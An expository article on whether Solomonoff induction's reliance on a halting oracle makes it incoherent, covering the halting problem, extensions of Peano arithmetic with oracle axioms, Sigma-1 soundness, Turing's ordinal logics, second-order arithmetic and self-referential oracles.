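# Halting oracles and the coherence of Solomonoff induction

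## What is Solomonoff induction, and why is it said to need a halting oracle?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form in the early 1970s. The rule uses every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by a weighted vote among them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes a textbook's claim that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies inferring the future from the past.

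No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to determine which programs eventually print the data and which run forever without printing it. No program can determine this in every case. Logicians call a hypothetical device that could do so a halting oracle. Because no computer can be a halting oracle, some critics conclude that Solomonoff induction is incoherent or even logically impossible. Whether that follows depends on what its definition contains.

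### Programs that stop and programs that do not

A program is a finite list of instructions, which can always be written as a finite string of 0s and 1s. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the standard mathematical model of a machine that runs programs, now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states and works on a tape of squares, one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on the current square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes state. Turing contended that these operations include all those used to compute a number.

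Turing also showed how to encode a machine's table of instructions as a single whole number. The number for a very simple machine, one that prints 010101 and so on without end, has several dozen digits. Because this number is data, one machine can read the description of another. Turing constructed a universal Turing machine, which can read the description of any other machine and print the same sequence that machine would. An everyday computer is close to a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is limited.

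Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, which of the two it will do. No program can perform this task. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in roughly this form. Suppose we have a checker, a program that correctly decides whether any program halts on any input. We can then write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses the checker to decide whether p halts when run on its own text. If the checker's result is that p halts, q loops forever; otherwise, q stops. When q is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's result. The checker is wrong about q, so a correct checker cannot exist.

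The argument is short enough to have surprised the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, whose own version needs one test and one jump. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) wrote that Turing had told him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, but that he had promptly forgotten the details and was left with an uneasy feeling that it must be long or complicated.

Hamkins and Nenu find neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the argument about q in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result. The logician Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958. Turing's machines have no provision for halting, since they are meant to print the digits of a number without end. He proved that no program can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, and then that none can decide whether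 a machine will ever print a particular symbol. Hamkins and Nenu regard this second problem as essentially the halting problem, so they accept a qualified attribution to him.

This history bears on Solomonoff induction because Solomonoff's programs also print digits one after another, and the difficulty is telling whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print again. Hamkins and Nenu show that this question is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Given a program and a moment in its run, one can write a second program that replays the first and halts if another digit appears after that moment, so deciding whether the second program halts also decides whether the first prints again. Conversely, one can modify any program to print nothing as it runs and a single digit when it would halt, so deciding whether the digit ever appears also decides whether the original program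 halts.

Waiting longer does not, in general, reveal whether a program will print anything more. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit whenever it finds a new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program eventually prints its last digit but keeps searching larger numbers, and nothing in its behaviour shows that the printing has ended. A program caught in a repeating loop is easier to identify because it returns to exactly the same configuration, which an observer can recognise.

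### Oracles and formal systems

The halting set is the set of all programs that halt. A halting oracle is an imagined device, or simply a function, that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program is in that set. Turing introduced the idea of an oracle in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. His only comment on how an oracle works was that it "cannot be a machine", a remark quoted in the essay *Alan Turing*. The same essay suggests that the oracle can be seen simply as a mathematical tool for exploring what would be computable relative to something uncomputable.

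An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also query an oracle during a computation and use the answer. A halting oracle determines whether ordinary programs halt, but it does not cover programs for oracle machines, which have their own halting problem.

A formal system lets us ask precisely whether talk of an oracle leads to contradiction. It consists of a language, axioms and rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

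PA can prove theorems about programs because every program has a number. If a program halts, PA proves that it does, because the complete record of the run is finite and can be written out as a proof. But PA can't prove non-halting for every program that runs forever. If it could, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through PA's proofs until it found one that settled whether a given program halts, and it could trust the result because PA never proves that a program halts when it does not. No computer can solve the halting problem, so some programs run forever without PA proving that they do. PA doesn't prove that these programs halt either, which makes it incomplete. Incompleteness is different from inconsistency, but people who raise the objection to Solomonoff induction tend to confuse the two.

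### The universal prior

Solomonoff's weighting of sequences goes by the name of the universal prior, or M. "Prior" is the term in Bayesian statistics for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. To define M, fix a universal machine of a slightly special kind, which reads a stream of input bits and prints a stream of output bits, and which never takes back a bit once it has printed it. Call the input the program. For any finite sequence x, such as 01, let M(x) be the sum

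M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where p runs over the programs that make the machine print something beginning with x. A program of one bit adds 1/2 to the sum, a program of two bits 1/4, a program of ten bits 1/1024.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those with no shorter initial piece that already makes the machine print x. If the input 110 makes the machine print x, then so do 1100 and 1101, and adding them would double-count inputs already covered by 110. If the input bits are chosen by fair coin tosses, the probability that they begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), and M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

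Prediction is then a matter of division. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is

M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is the sequence x with b added at the end. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. A program whose output conflicts with the data drops out, the others keep their relative weights, and the next bit gets as much probability as the surviving programs that print it. The interest of the rule lies in a theorem: if the data come from any computable source, however complicated, the predictions converge on the correct probabilities.

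M depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a fixed prefix, so for any two machines, the two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor. But Sterkenburg points out that for a particular sequence, a suitable pair of machines can make this factor as large as one likes, and he reports that many people regard this as a main challenge for the theory. A halting oracle would not remove this challenge, which is separate from the objection about computability.

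Two technical properties of M matter for what follows. An ordinary probability measure gives the empty sequence probability 1, and it divides the probability of each sequence x exactly between x0 and x1. M satisfies only the corresponding inequality:

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x).

Such an assignment is a semimeasure. The probabilities of x's two continuations can add up to less than M(x), because the weight of programs that print x and then nothing more counts towards M(x) but towards neither continuation.

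M is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below with estimates that never fall. Stage s of the procedure runs every program of at most s bits for s steps and adds up the weights of those that have printed x by then, counting no input twice. Those programs will also have printed x by stage s + 1, possibly along with others, so the estimate cannot decrease. It converges on M(x) because any program that ever prints x does so after finitely many steps. But the procedure doesn't show when the estimate is close to M(x). After a million stages, the estimate may be almost exact, or it may still omit the large weight of a very short program that has yet to print x.

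### Four programs

Suppose a machine has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1, and any series of coin tosses begins with exactly one of them. The data so far are 01. Program 10 has printed 010, which matches the data and gives 0 as the next bit. Program 110 has printed 011, which also matches but gives 1. Program 111 is ruled out because its first bit was 1. Program 0, which has half the total weight, has been running for a long time and has printed nothing.

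If the program stays silent for ever, it contributes nothing to M(01), which is then 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the next bit is 0 with probability 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3. If it instead prints 011 after another billion steps, its weight of 1/2 belonged in the sum all along. M(01) is then 7/8, and the probability of a 0 is 1/4 divided by 7/8, or 2/7. The favoured prediction changes from 0 to 1, though the data are the same in both cases.

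| What program 0 eventually does | M(01) | M(010) | M(011) | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints nothing, ever | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Prints 011 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| Prints 010 | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Prints 01 and then nothing more | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/7 | 1/7 |

A halting oracle would remove the doubt. One could write a program that runs program 0 and halts as soon as the output begins with 01, write two more for 010 and 011, and ask the oracle whether each one halts. The three answers would show which row is correct. Without an oracle, someone who wants to make a prediction has to guess or wait without knowing how long.

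The difficulty arises because a program's weight in M does not depend on its running time. A program that needs a billion steps to print the data counts as much as one of the same length that prints them at once. Excluding every program that exceeds a time limit would produce a rule that a computer can follow, but that rule would make different predictions and would need its own proof that it predicts well.

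The example also shows why the predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. As program 0 runs, the estimate of M(01) can only rise, from 3/8 to 7/8. The estimated probability of a 0 is a quotient of two numbers that can only rise, but the quotient itself can fall to 2/7 if the program prints 011 or rise to 6/7 if it prints 010. With infinitely many programs instead of four, such revisions can keep coming, and the predictions are only limit computable, meaning that the estimates converge but we can't tell when they are close.

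### What the critics object to

In a long dialogue explaining Solomonoff induction, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it with Claude Shannon's method for perfect chess. Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could play without error by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could complete that search, but Yudkowsky thinks the description clarified what playing chess requires, and that Solomonoff did something similar for the theory of knowledge. Several readers rejected the comparison in the comments. The tree of chess games is enormous but finite, so an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could search all of it. One commenter argued that Solomonoff induction requires not just infinite time but "doing something literally logically impossible", since the prior is as uncomputable as the halting problem. This reader sees a large difference between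 problems that a computer could solve with unbounded time and problems that a computer cannot solve by definition, and considers an ideal of the second kind much less useful for making ideas precise.

Another reader replied that truly infinite computation would be enough, because a machine that could complete infinitely many steps could run an ordinary program forever and then report whether it had halted. The critic objected that if infinite time made halting decidable, one could build a machine that halts on its own description exactly when it does not. The reader answered that the critic had changed the problem. An infinite machine can decide whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether infinite machines do, so "the halting problem" refers to a harder task each time the machines become more powerful. By the end, the two agreed on most of the mathematics but still disagreed about whether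 the word "impossible" was appropriate.

Part of the reason is that the word covers three different charges.

One reading is that the definition of M contradicts itself, like "the largest whole number", which seems to describe something but leads to a contradiction when worked through. The correct halting checker in the proof above is contradictory in the same way, provided it has to be a program. The objection would be that the definition of M tacitly requires such a checker, or an oracle whose existence leads to a contradiction for some other reason.

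Someone could grant that M exists and still object to using its probabilities as degrees of belief. Philosophers of probability call a person's degrees of belief incoherent when they break the axioms of probability. The last row of the table seems to break them, because it gives probability 2/7 to the next bit being 0 and 1/7 to its being 1, leaving 4/7 assigned to neither. "Incoherent" can also describe a definition that contradicts itself, which is a separate problem.

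The remaining charge is that nothing could carry out the procedure. Of the three charges, this is the closest to what the comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue argues, and the halting problem bears on it most directly. Its strength depends on which machines one allows, how exact the result has to be, and what one wanted the ideal for. The three charges need separate answers, since answering one does not answer the other two.

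## Can a halting oracle be added to a formal system without contradiction?

One objection to Solomonoff induction is that its definition tacitly requires a halting oracle, and that the existence of such an oracle leads to a contradiction. We can test the second claim by adding an oracle to a formal system and seeing what follows. We could add a name for the halting set, the oracle's answers to every halting question, or an axiom that halting sets exist. PA is compatible with all of these. Adding the answers requires the most care, because some consistent formal systems become inconsistent when we add a correct oracle's answers as axioms.

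### A name for the halting set

PA has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for programs. But since programs have numbers, and the records of their runs do too, it can express "program e halts" as

there is a number s that encodes a complete halting run of program e.

We can check a particular s mechanically by decoding it and verifying that the record begins with e's starting configuration, that each line follows from the one before by e's instructions, and that the last line is a halt. Logicians call a statement of this form, "there is a number with a given mechanically checkable property", a Sigma-1 statement. Its negation, "no number has the property", is a Pi-1 statement.

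Suppose we add a new symbol H to PA, with the single axiom that H(e) holds exactly when the formula above does. Any proof that uses H becomes an ordinary PA proof if we replace H with the formula wherever it appears. This works even for proofs by induction on statements that contain H, since PA allows induction on every formula of its own language. The extension is therefore conservative, meaning that it proves nothing in the original language that PA did not already prove. In particular, if the extended system proved 0 = 1, so would PA.

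The usual proof that no program is a correct halting checker also works in this system. It shows that every program differs from H on some input, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. PA can therefore prove that H is uncomputable, and the proof gives no reason to doubt that H is well defined.

In set theory, the halting set is itself an object. ZFC, the standard list of axioms for sets, includes the axiom of separation, under which the members of a given set that meet a condition expressible in the language of set theory form a set. Applying this axiom to the whole numbers with the condition "is the number of a program that halts" gives the halting set, just as the condition "is prime" gives the set of primes. If the existence of the halting set led to a contradiction, ZFC would be inconsistent. By the argument about H, a contradiction that used only arithmetic and the definition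 of halting would already be a contradiction in PA.

However, the name H adds no information about whether particular programs halt. PA proves that every program either halts or does not, because "A or not A" is a law of classical logic, but it does not always prove which, and adding H does not settle the cases PA leaves open.

### All the answers as axioms

We could instead add the oracle's answers as axioms. For each program e, the new system has the axiom "e halts" if e halts and "e never halts" if it does not. We write PA* for PA with all these axioms, and T* for any other formal system T extended in the same way.

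The axioms of the form "e halts" are redundant, since PA already proves each of them. All the new strength comes from the axioms of the form "e never halts". One of these is about a program that searches PA's proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. This program never halts, because PA is consistent, so PA* has an axiom that amounts to the consistency of PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA can't prove its own consistency.

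Let T be any formal system that includes PA, and let T* be T with the halting oracle's answers added as axioms. Then T* is consistent if and only if T is Sigma-1 sound, meaning that T never proves that a program halts when it does not.

If T is not Sigma-1 sound, it proves that some program e halts when e in fact runs forever. The correct answer, "e never halts", is an axiom of T*, so T* is inconsistent.

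For the other direction, suppose that T* is inconsistent. A proof of a contradiction in T* is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers. We can ignore answers of the form "e halts", because T already proves them. Suppose the remaining answers are "a never halts" and "b never halts". Together they contradict T, so T proves that a or b halts. Let d be a program that runs a and b in alternating steps and halts as soon as either does. T then proves that d halts. But the oracle's answers are correct, so neither a nor b ever halts, and d doesn't either. T therefore proves that a program halts when it does not, which means that T is not Sigma-1 sound. The same argument works for any nonempty finite list of answers. If no answers remain, T is itself inconsistent and proves everything, including false claims that programs halt.

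Turing used a similar device in his 1939 paper, but he merged two searches into one, with even numbers for one search and odd numbers for the other, instead of running programs side by side. He called a system valid if every statement of a certain class that it proved was true. He showed that a system is valid exactly when it never proves that some number has a checkable property while also proving, for each natural number separately, that it lacks the property. For the systems he was considering, this condition is equivalent to Sigma-1 soundness.

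PA is Sigma-1 sound. Its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules of proof preserve truth, so everything it proves is true, including what it proves about programs. The oracle's answers are also true, and a set of true statements can't contain a contradiction. PA can't carry out this argument itself, because a system that could prove its own Sigma-1 soundness could also prove its own consistency. ZFC can carry it out for PA. The answers can also be added to ZFC without contradiction if ZFC is Sigma-1 sound, but that has to be assumed, since ZFC can't prove its own Sigma-1 soundness if it is consistent.

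### A consistent system that a correct oracle contradicts

Consistency alone is too weak a condition. In a standard example, we add to PA the false axiom that the program searching for a contradiction in PA halts. The new system is PA + "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent if PA is.

If PA is consistent, then PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent too, even though it looks contradictory. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA could prove that a search for a contradiction in PA never halts. That would be a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

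The system even proves its own inconsistency, as the mathematics blogger Yan Sheng explains. It has an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent, and because it includes all of PA, any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the system. It therefore proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, yet for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that this number does not encode one.

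Logicians call such a system omega-inconsistent. *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption* (2022) defines a system as omega-consistent if there is no property that it proves of each number separately while also proving that not every number has it. Every system whose theorems are all true, such as PA, is omega-consistent. An omega-inconsistent system can be free of contradiction because no single proof can check all the numbers one by one.

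A model of a formal system is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The models of PA + "PA is inconsistent" contain the ordinary whole numbers and, after all of them, extra "numbers" that can't be reached by counting from 0. In such a model, the search for a contradiction in PA halts, but the number of steps it takes is one of these extra numbers. The axioms of PA can't exclude these models, so "halts" in the system can have a meaning that no real run of the program would satisfy.

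A correct oracle uses the ordinary sense of halting, so it answers that the search never halts, which contradicts the false axiom. The axiom is at fault because it was already wrong about the program before anyone consulted the oracle. In *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, van Oosten (2013) notes that PA + "PA is inconsistent" is not Sigma-1 sound, meaning that it proves some false Sigma-1 statements. Koskensilta (2006), in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, points out that Gödel's second theorem in its general form prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency, but a consistent system that is not Sigma-1 sound may wrongly prove that it is inconsistent.

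A consistent system that includes PA can be wrong about whether a program halts only by proving that it halts when it doesn't. If a program does halt, the system can prove this from the record of the run, so it would contradict itself if it also proved that the program never halts. Raatikainen (2011), in *Inconsistency of P*, states the general fact that a system able to prove every true Sigma-1 statement is consistent if and only if it proves no false Pi-1 statement. Consistency therefore guarantees that the system's "never halts" theorems are true but not that its "halts" theorems are, so adding an oracle also requires Sigma-1 soundness.

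### Gödel's theorems and the extended system

PA* settles every halting question without violating Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which applies only to consistent systems whose axioms a program can list. No program can list the axioms of PA*, because we could then solve the halting problem by looking up the answers in the list. PA* is a definite collection of statements, but a computer can't in general check proofs in it, because only an oracle could verify that a supposed axiom is one.

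Some famous problems can be stated as a single halting question. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that is not such a sum. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, and PA* includes that fact as an axiom. If it is false, PA already refutes it, because checking the counterexample is a finite calculation. PA* therefore settles the conjecture, though a mathematician would learn very little about primes from a one-line proof that cites the oracle.

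The construction of PA* does not guarantee that it can prove or refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many twin primes. For any particular number n, a halting oracle can determine whether there is a twin pair above n, since an ordinary program can search for one. But the conjecture says that there is such a pair for every n, which involves infinitely many cases. A program for an oracle machine can check n = 1, then n = 2 and so on, and halt at the first n with no twin pair above it. This program halts exactly when the conjecture is false, but because it uses the oracle, the axioms of PA* do not state whether it halts. PA* might still prove or refute the conjecture some other way, as PA might.

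PA* is still incomplete, because some oracle programs run forever without PA* being able to prove it. PA* can express the statement that a given oracle program halts, because the oracle's behaviour is definable in arithmetic. When an oracle program does halt, PA* proves it, since the run includes only finitely many questions to the oracle and PA* has the answer to each. If PA* also proved non-halting for every oracle program that runs forever, an oracle machine could decide which oracle programs halt by using its oracle to list the axioms of PA* and then searching through the proofs. That is impossible, because the usual argument, in which a program does the opposite of a halting checker's answer, also applies to oracle machines.

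Turing gave a version of this argument in 1939 for machines that print digits without end. If an oracle machine could determine which oracle machines print infinitely many digits, another oracle machine could go through those machines in order and print, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. This new machine would itself print infinitely many digits, so it would be the Kth machine for some K, and its Kth digit would have to be the opposite of itself.

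Turing's oracle was one level stronger than a halting oracle. He defined it to determine whether a given computable function takes the value 0 infinitely often, so it would settle the twin prime conjecture in one step. He also showed how to put the Riemann hypothesis into this form. But like a halting oracle, his oracle could not answer the same kind of question about machines that used it.

We can extend the system further by adding the correct answers for programs that use a halting oracle, then for programs that use an oracle for those, and so on. Every system in the series is consistent because all its axioms are true. Together the systems contain every true statement in the language of PA, so their union is both consistent and complete. This is also compatible with Gödel's theorem, which implies only that no program can list the union's axioms. In this case, no oracle from any stage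 of the series could list them either.

### An oracle for provability

Critics and defenders of ideal reasoners sometimes imagine a provability oracle, which decides whether a formal system proves a given statement. For Peano arithmetic, this oracle has the same power as a halting oracle.

We can use a halting oracle to find out whether PA proves a statement. We write a program that generates PA's proofs one after another and halts if it reaches one that ends in the statement, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. The oracle answers only yes or no, but if the answer is yes, running the program will eventually find the proof.

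Conversely, given a provability oracle, we can find out whether program e halts by asking whether PA proves "e halts". If e halts, PA proves it. If e does not halt, PA has no such proof, because PA is Sigma-1 sound. This direction requires the system to be sound. If we used an oracle that correctly reported what PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves, the same method would lead us to conclude wrongly that the search for a contradiction in PA halts.

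The translation also explains how an oracle for provability in a system can settle questions that the system can't. For a program e that runs forever, PA often has no proof either way. PA can't in general prove that "e halts" has no proof, so it can't use the absence of a proof to show that e runs forever. Someone who has the provability oracle and trusts PA's soundness can draw that conclusion from the oracle's answer.

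With a halting oracle, we could determine whether ZFC, or any other system whose axioms a program can list, proves a statement, refutes it or does neither. If the system does neither, the oracle would not in general let us determine whether the statement is true, so a good deal of mathematics would remain open.

### Turing's ordinal logics

Turing introduced oracles while studying how far one could get around Gödel's theorem by repeatedly adding axioms that the theorem shows to be missing. *Ordinal logics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes the natural first case, in which one starts with a formal system, adds the statement that it is consistent, then adds the statement that the resulting system is consistent, and continues.

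In the version Turing studied most closely, the starting system was a form of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Each step added, for every statement F, the axiom "if the previous system proves F, then F". When F is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this axiom implies that the previous system is consistent. One can combine all the finite stages into a system at stage ω, the first ordinal after the finite numbers, and then continue to ω + 1 and beyond. Describing these later stages to a machine requires a notation for ordinals, which is itself a kind of program. An ordinal logic is a uniform method that turns any such notation into a formal system.

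Turing proved that if a system in this series is valid in his sense, so is the next. The construction is therefore reliable only if the starting system is valid, which he regarded as a weakness because nobody knew whether that system proved only truths. A system must meet the same condition before a correct oracle's answers can be added to it without contradiction.

Turing then proved that every true Pi-1 statement, such as "this program never halts", has a proof somewhere in the series, no later than stage ω + 1. This appears to do with formal systems what PA* does with an oracle, but the proof relies on a trick with the notation. Given a statement that some checkable property holds of every number, Turing wrote a notation that tests the numbers one by one as it unfolds. As long as the tests succeed, it produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so names ω. If a test failed, it would produce its own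 successor instead. The system belonging to the notation would then include an axiom asserting that system's own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

The starting system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves that if the property fails for some number, the system at the supposed stage ω is inconsistent. The system one stage later has an axiom that rules out this inconsistency, so it proves that the property holds for every number.

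Turing called the theorem "of no value". It shows that if Fermat's last theorem is true, which nobody then knew, the series contains a proof of it. But using that proof requires knowing that the notation really names an ordinal, which is true exactly when Fermat's last theorem is true. Turing had also shown that no program can tell which formulas are ordinal notations. Each system in the series has axioms that a program can list, so no single system contains all the oracle's answers. The uncomputable step is choosing the right system.

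Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, which arranges the steps so that those judgements are hard to doubt. Gödel had shown that no formal system could replace intuition entirely, so Turing hoped for an ordinal logic that would confine intuition to judging that a formula names an ordinal and leave the rest to a machine. One might then measure a theorem's depth by the size of the ordinal its proof requires. But Turing found that an ordinal logic cannot be complete if what it proves depends only on the ordinal. Two notations for the same ordinal can lead to systems that prove different theorems, so a theorem has no well-defined depth. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, considers the results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing.

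### An axiom that halting sets exist

PA has variables only for numbers, so it can describe halting but has no halting set among its objects. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of whole numbers, so it can express the statement that a halting set exists, which a system may prove, refute or leave open. In *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, Simpson (2006) examines which axioms about the existence of sets are needed to prove many theorems of ordinary mathematics, and he shows exactly how strong the assumption that halting sets exist is.

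His weakest system is RCA0, short for "recursive comprehension axiom", where "recursive" is an older word for computable. Roughly, it guarantees that a set exists if a program can compute it from sets already given. One model of RCA0 has the ordinary whole numbers as its numbers and exactly the computable sets as its sets. In this model every program still halts or runs forever, and the formula for halting has its usual meaning, but no set contains exactly the programs that halt. Another model has every set of whole numbers, including the halting set. RCA0 therefore neither proves nor refutes that a halting set exists, and adding one to RCA0 creates no contradiction unless RCA0 is already inconsistent.

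We can add the axiom that every set has a halting set, meaning that for any set X there is a set of exactly those oracle programs that halt when X is their oracle. If X is empty, the oracle adds no information, and this is the ordinary halting set. The resulting system is equivalent to ACA0, short for "arithmetical comprehension axiom", which guarantees a set for every condition that quantifies only over numbers. They are equivalent because a condition with one "there is a number" in front corresponds to a halting question, and we can handle conditions with more quantifiers by repeatedly taking the halting set of the previous halting set.

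An axiom that provides only the ordinary halting set is weaker than ACA0, which provides a halting set for every set. The sets that a machine can compute with an ordinary halting oracle form a model of RCA0. This model contains the ordinary halting set but not the halting set for machines that use that set as an oracle.

Simpson shows that any statement about numbers alone that ACA0 proves is already a theorem of PA, even though ACA0 also proves that many uncomputable sets exist. The proof takes an arbitrary model of PA and adds every set of its numbers that a formula of PA can define, where the formula may mention particular numbers in the model. The result is a model of ACA0 with the same numbers. If PA doesn't prove a statement about numbers, the statement is false in some model of PA. It is still false after the definable sets are added, so ACA0 doesn't prove it either. In particular,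 ACA0 is consistent if PA is.

The comparison has to be with PA because RCA0 proves less about numbers than PA does. RCA0 allows proof by induction only for a restricted class of statements. Adding the axiom about halting sets to RCA0 therefore yields new theorems about numbers, bringing its arithmetic exactly to the strength of PA.

The same construction shows that an axiom that the halting set exists doesn't guarantee correct answers about which programs halt. The construction works for any model of PA, including those that satisfy the statement "PA is inconsistent." So ACA0 remains consistent if we add the false axiom that the search for a contradiction in PA halts. The resulting system proves that the halting set exists and contains this search, which a correct oracle would exclude. The existence axiom requires only that some set fit the definition, so anything false the system proves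 about which programs halt carries over to what it proves about that set.

Rejecting the halting set, on the other hand, means giving up a basic theorem of calculus. Simpson shows that over RCA0, ACA0 is equivalent to the statement that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound. An example from his book shows how the limit of such a sequence can contain all the information in a halting set. Programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a computer runs them all in parallel, listing each one when it halts. When program n appears on the list, the computer adds 2^(−n) to a running total. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the total goes from 1/8 to 5/8 to 21/32. The total only rises and never exceeds 1, so by the theorem it approaches a limit r.

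Anyone who knew r could solve the halting problem. They could find out whether program 4 halts, for example, by waiting until the total is less than 1/16 below r. If program 4 has not halted by then, it never will, because it would add 1/16 and push the total past r. So r is uncomputable, even though each total is a fraction that a computer can calculate. The staged estimates of M(x) in Solomonoff induction are also computable fractions that only rise and never exceed 1.

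Anyone who holds that the halting set cannot exist therefore has to give up this theorem or replace it with a weaker one, as constructive mathematicians do for other reasons. The same applies to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, because it is also equivalent to ACA0 over RCA0.

There are stronger axioms of the same kind. ACA0 proves that the halting set has a halting set, that this one has another, and so on for any fixed number of repetitions. *Variants of ACA* (Hirst 2011) lists a further axiom, under which, for every set and every n, one can take the halting set n times in succession, starting from that set. For any given complexity, this axiom provides a set of the true arithmetical statements of that complexity, and with these sets one can check that every line of a PA proof is true. The system with this axiom therefore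 proves that PA is consistent, which neither PA nor ACA0 can do. An even stronger axiom provides a single set that combines all the finite stages.

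## When does adding an oracle lead to contradiction, and can that be avoided?

A halting oracle for ordinary programs creates no contradiction in PA, partly because ordinary programs can't consult an oracle. The critics' claim is true of a stronger oracle, since it would be contradictory for an oracle to answer correctly about every machine, including the machines that consult it.

### A machine that does the opposite

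Suppose H is such an oracle. Given the text of any machine p, H correctly answers whether p halts when run on its own text, even if p queries H during the run. We build a machine D that passes its input, a text p, to H. D then loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. An oracle machine can carry out these steps, so H must answer correctly about D too.

When D runs on its own text, it queries H about whether D halts on that text. D loops if H answers yes and halts if H answers no, so H can't answer this query correctly.

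D works like the program q in the usual proof about halting checkers. That proof rules out only checkers that are programs, but the argument about D doesn't depend on how H finds its answers. H would be wrong about D whether it were a program, an infinite table or a supernatural being, so H cannot exist.

The difference also shows in the axioms. A name for the ordinary halting set is harmless because the formula that defines it doesn't contain the name. The axiom for the stronger oracle would be

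H(e) holds exactly when e halts on its own text with H as its oracle.

Here H appears on both sides, so we can't eliminate it by substituting its definition. Adding this axiom to PA lets us prove 0 = 1 in a few lines. The Sigma-1 soundness of PA doesn't prevent this, because there is no set of correct answers to add.

Forbidding machines from asking about themselves would not prevent contradictions either. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two machines playing Matching Pennies, a game in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both machines are deterministic, each has the other's program text, and each can correctly predict the other. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But then the first predicts tails and plays tails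 too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. This happens even though each machine asks only about its opponent, because each machine's choice depends on the other's.

### Whether infinite time would help

D is the self-contradicting machine that the critic described under Yudkowsky's dialogue. Whether D shows that infinite time would not help depends on which machines the infinite computation is supposed to test for halting.

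*Infinite Time Turing Machines* gives a precise model of such computations. A machine runs through steps 0, 1, 2 and so on like an ordinary Turing machine, but after all of these it reaches step ω, then ω + 1, and can continue from there. It can decide whether an ordinary program halts by setting one square to 0, simulating the program, and changing the square to 1 if the program halts. At step ω the square contains the answer. So the reader who replied that truly infinite computation would be enough was right about ordinary programs.

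But every new model of computation brings a new halting problem, as *Infinite Time Turing Machines: Supertask Computation* points out. The usual argument shows that infinite-time machines can't solve their own halting problem. They can only confirm that such a machine halts, by simulating it until it does. No fixed countable number of steps, even an infinite ordinal, is always long enough to wait, because a single program can take any such number of steps to halt, depending on its input.

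### A ladder of oracles

One way to avoid the contradiction is to let each oracle answer only about weaker machines. The first oracle, H0, answers no to every question, so machines with H0 are no stronger than ordinary programs. H1 correctly answers whether a machine halts on its own text when run with H0, H2 does the same for machines run with H1, and so on. H1 is a halting oracle in the usual sense. Logicians call the step from each oracle to the next the Turing jump.

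Each oracle's definition refers only to the one before it, so we can add names for all of them to PA without contradiction. D's text stays the same, and only the oracle attached to it changes. With H0, D receives the answer no and stops, so H1 must answer yes about D. With H1, D receives that yes and loops, so H2 must answer no.

| Oracle attached to D | Answer that D receives about its own text | What D then does |
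|---|---|---|
| H0 | no | stops |
| H1 | yes | loops |
| H2 | no | stops |
| H3 | yes | loops |

From the second row on, every answer is correct about the row above. In every row, D does the opposite of the answer, but this isn't an error, because H2, for example, only has to be right about machines that use H1. Instead of a contradiction, we get answers that alternate forever. We can combine H0, H1, H2 and so on into a single oracle and build more oracles from there, but D does the opposite of the combined oracle's answer too.

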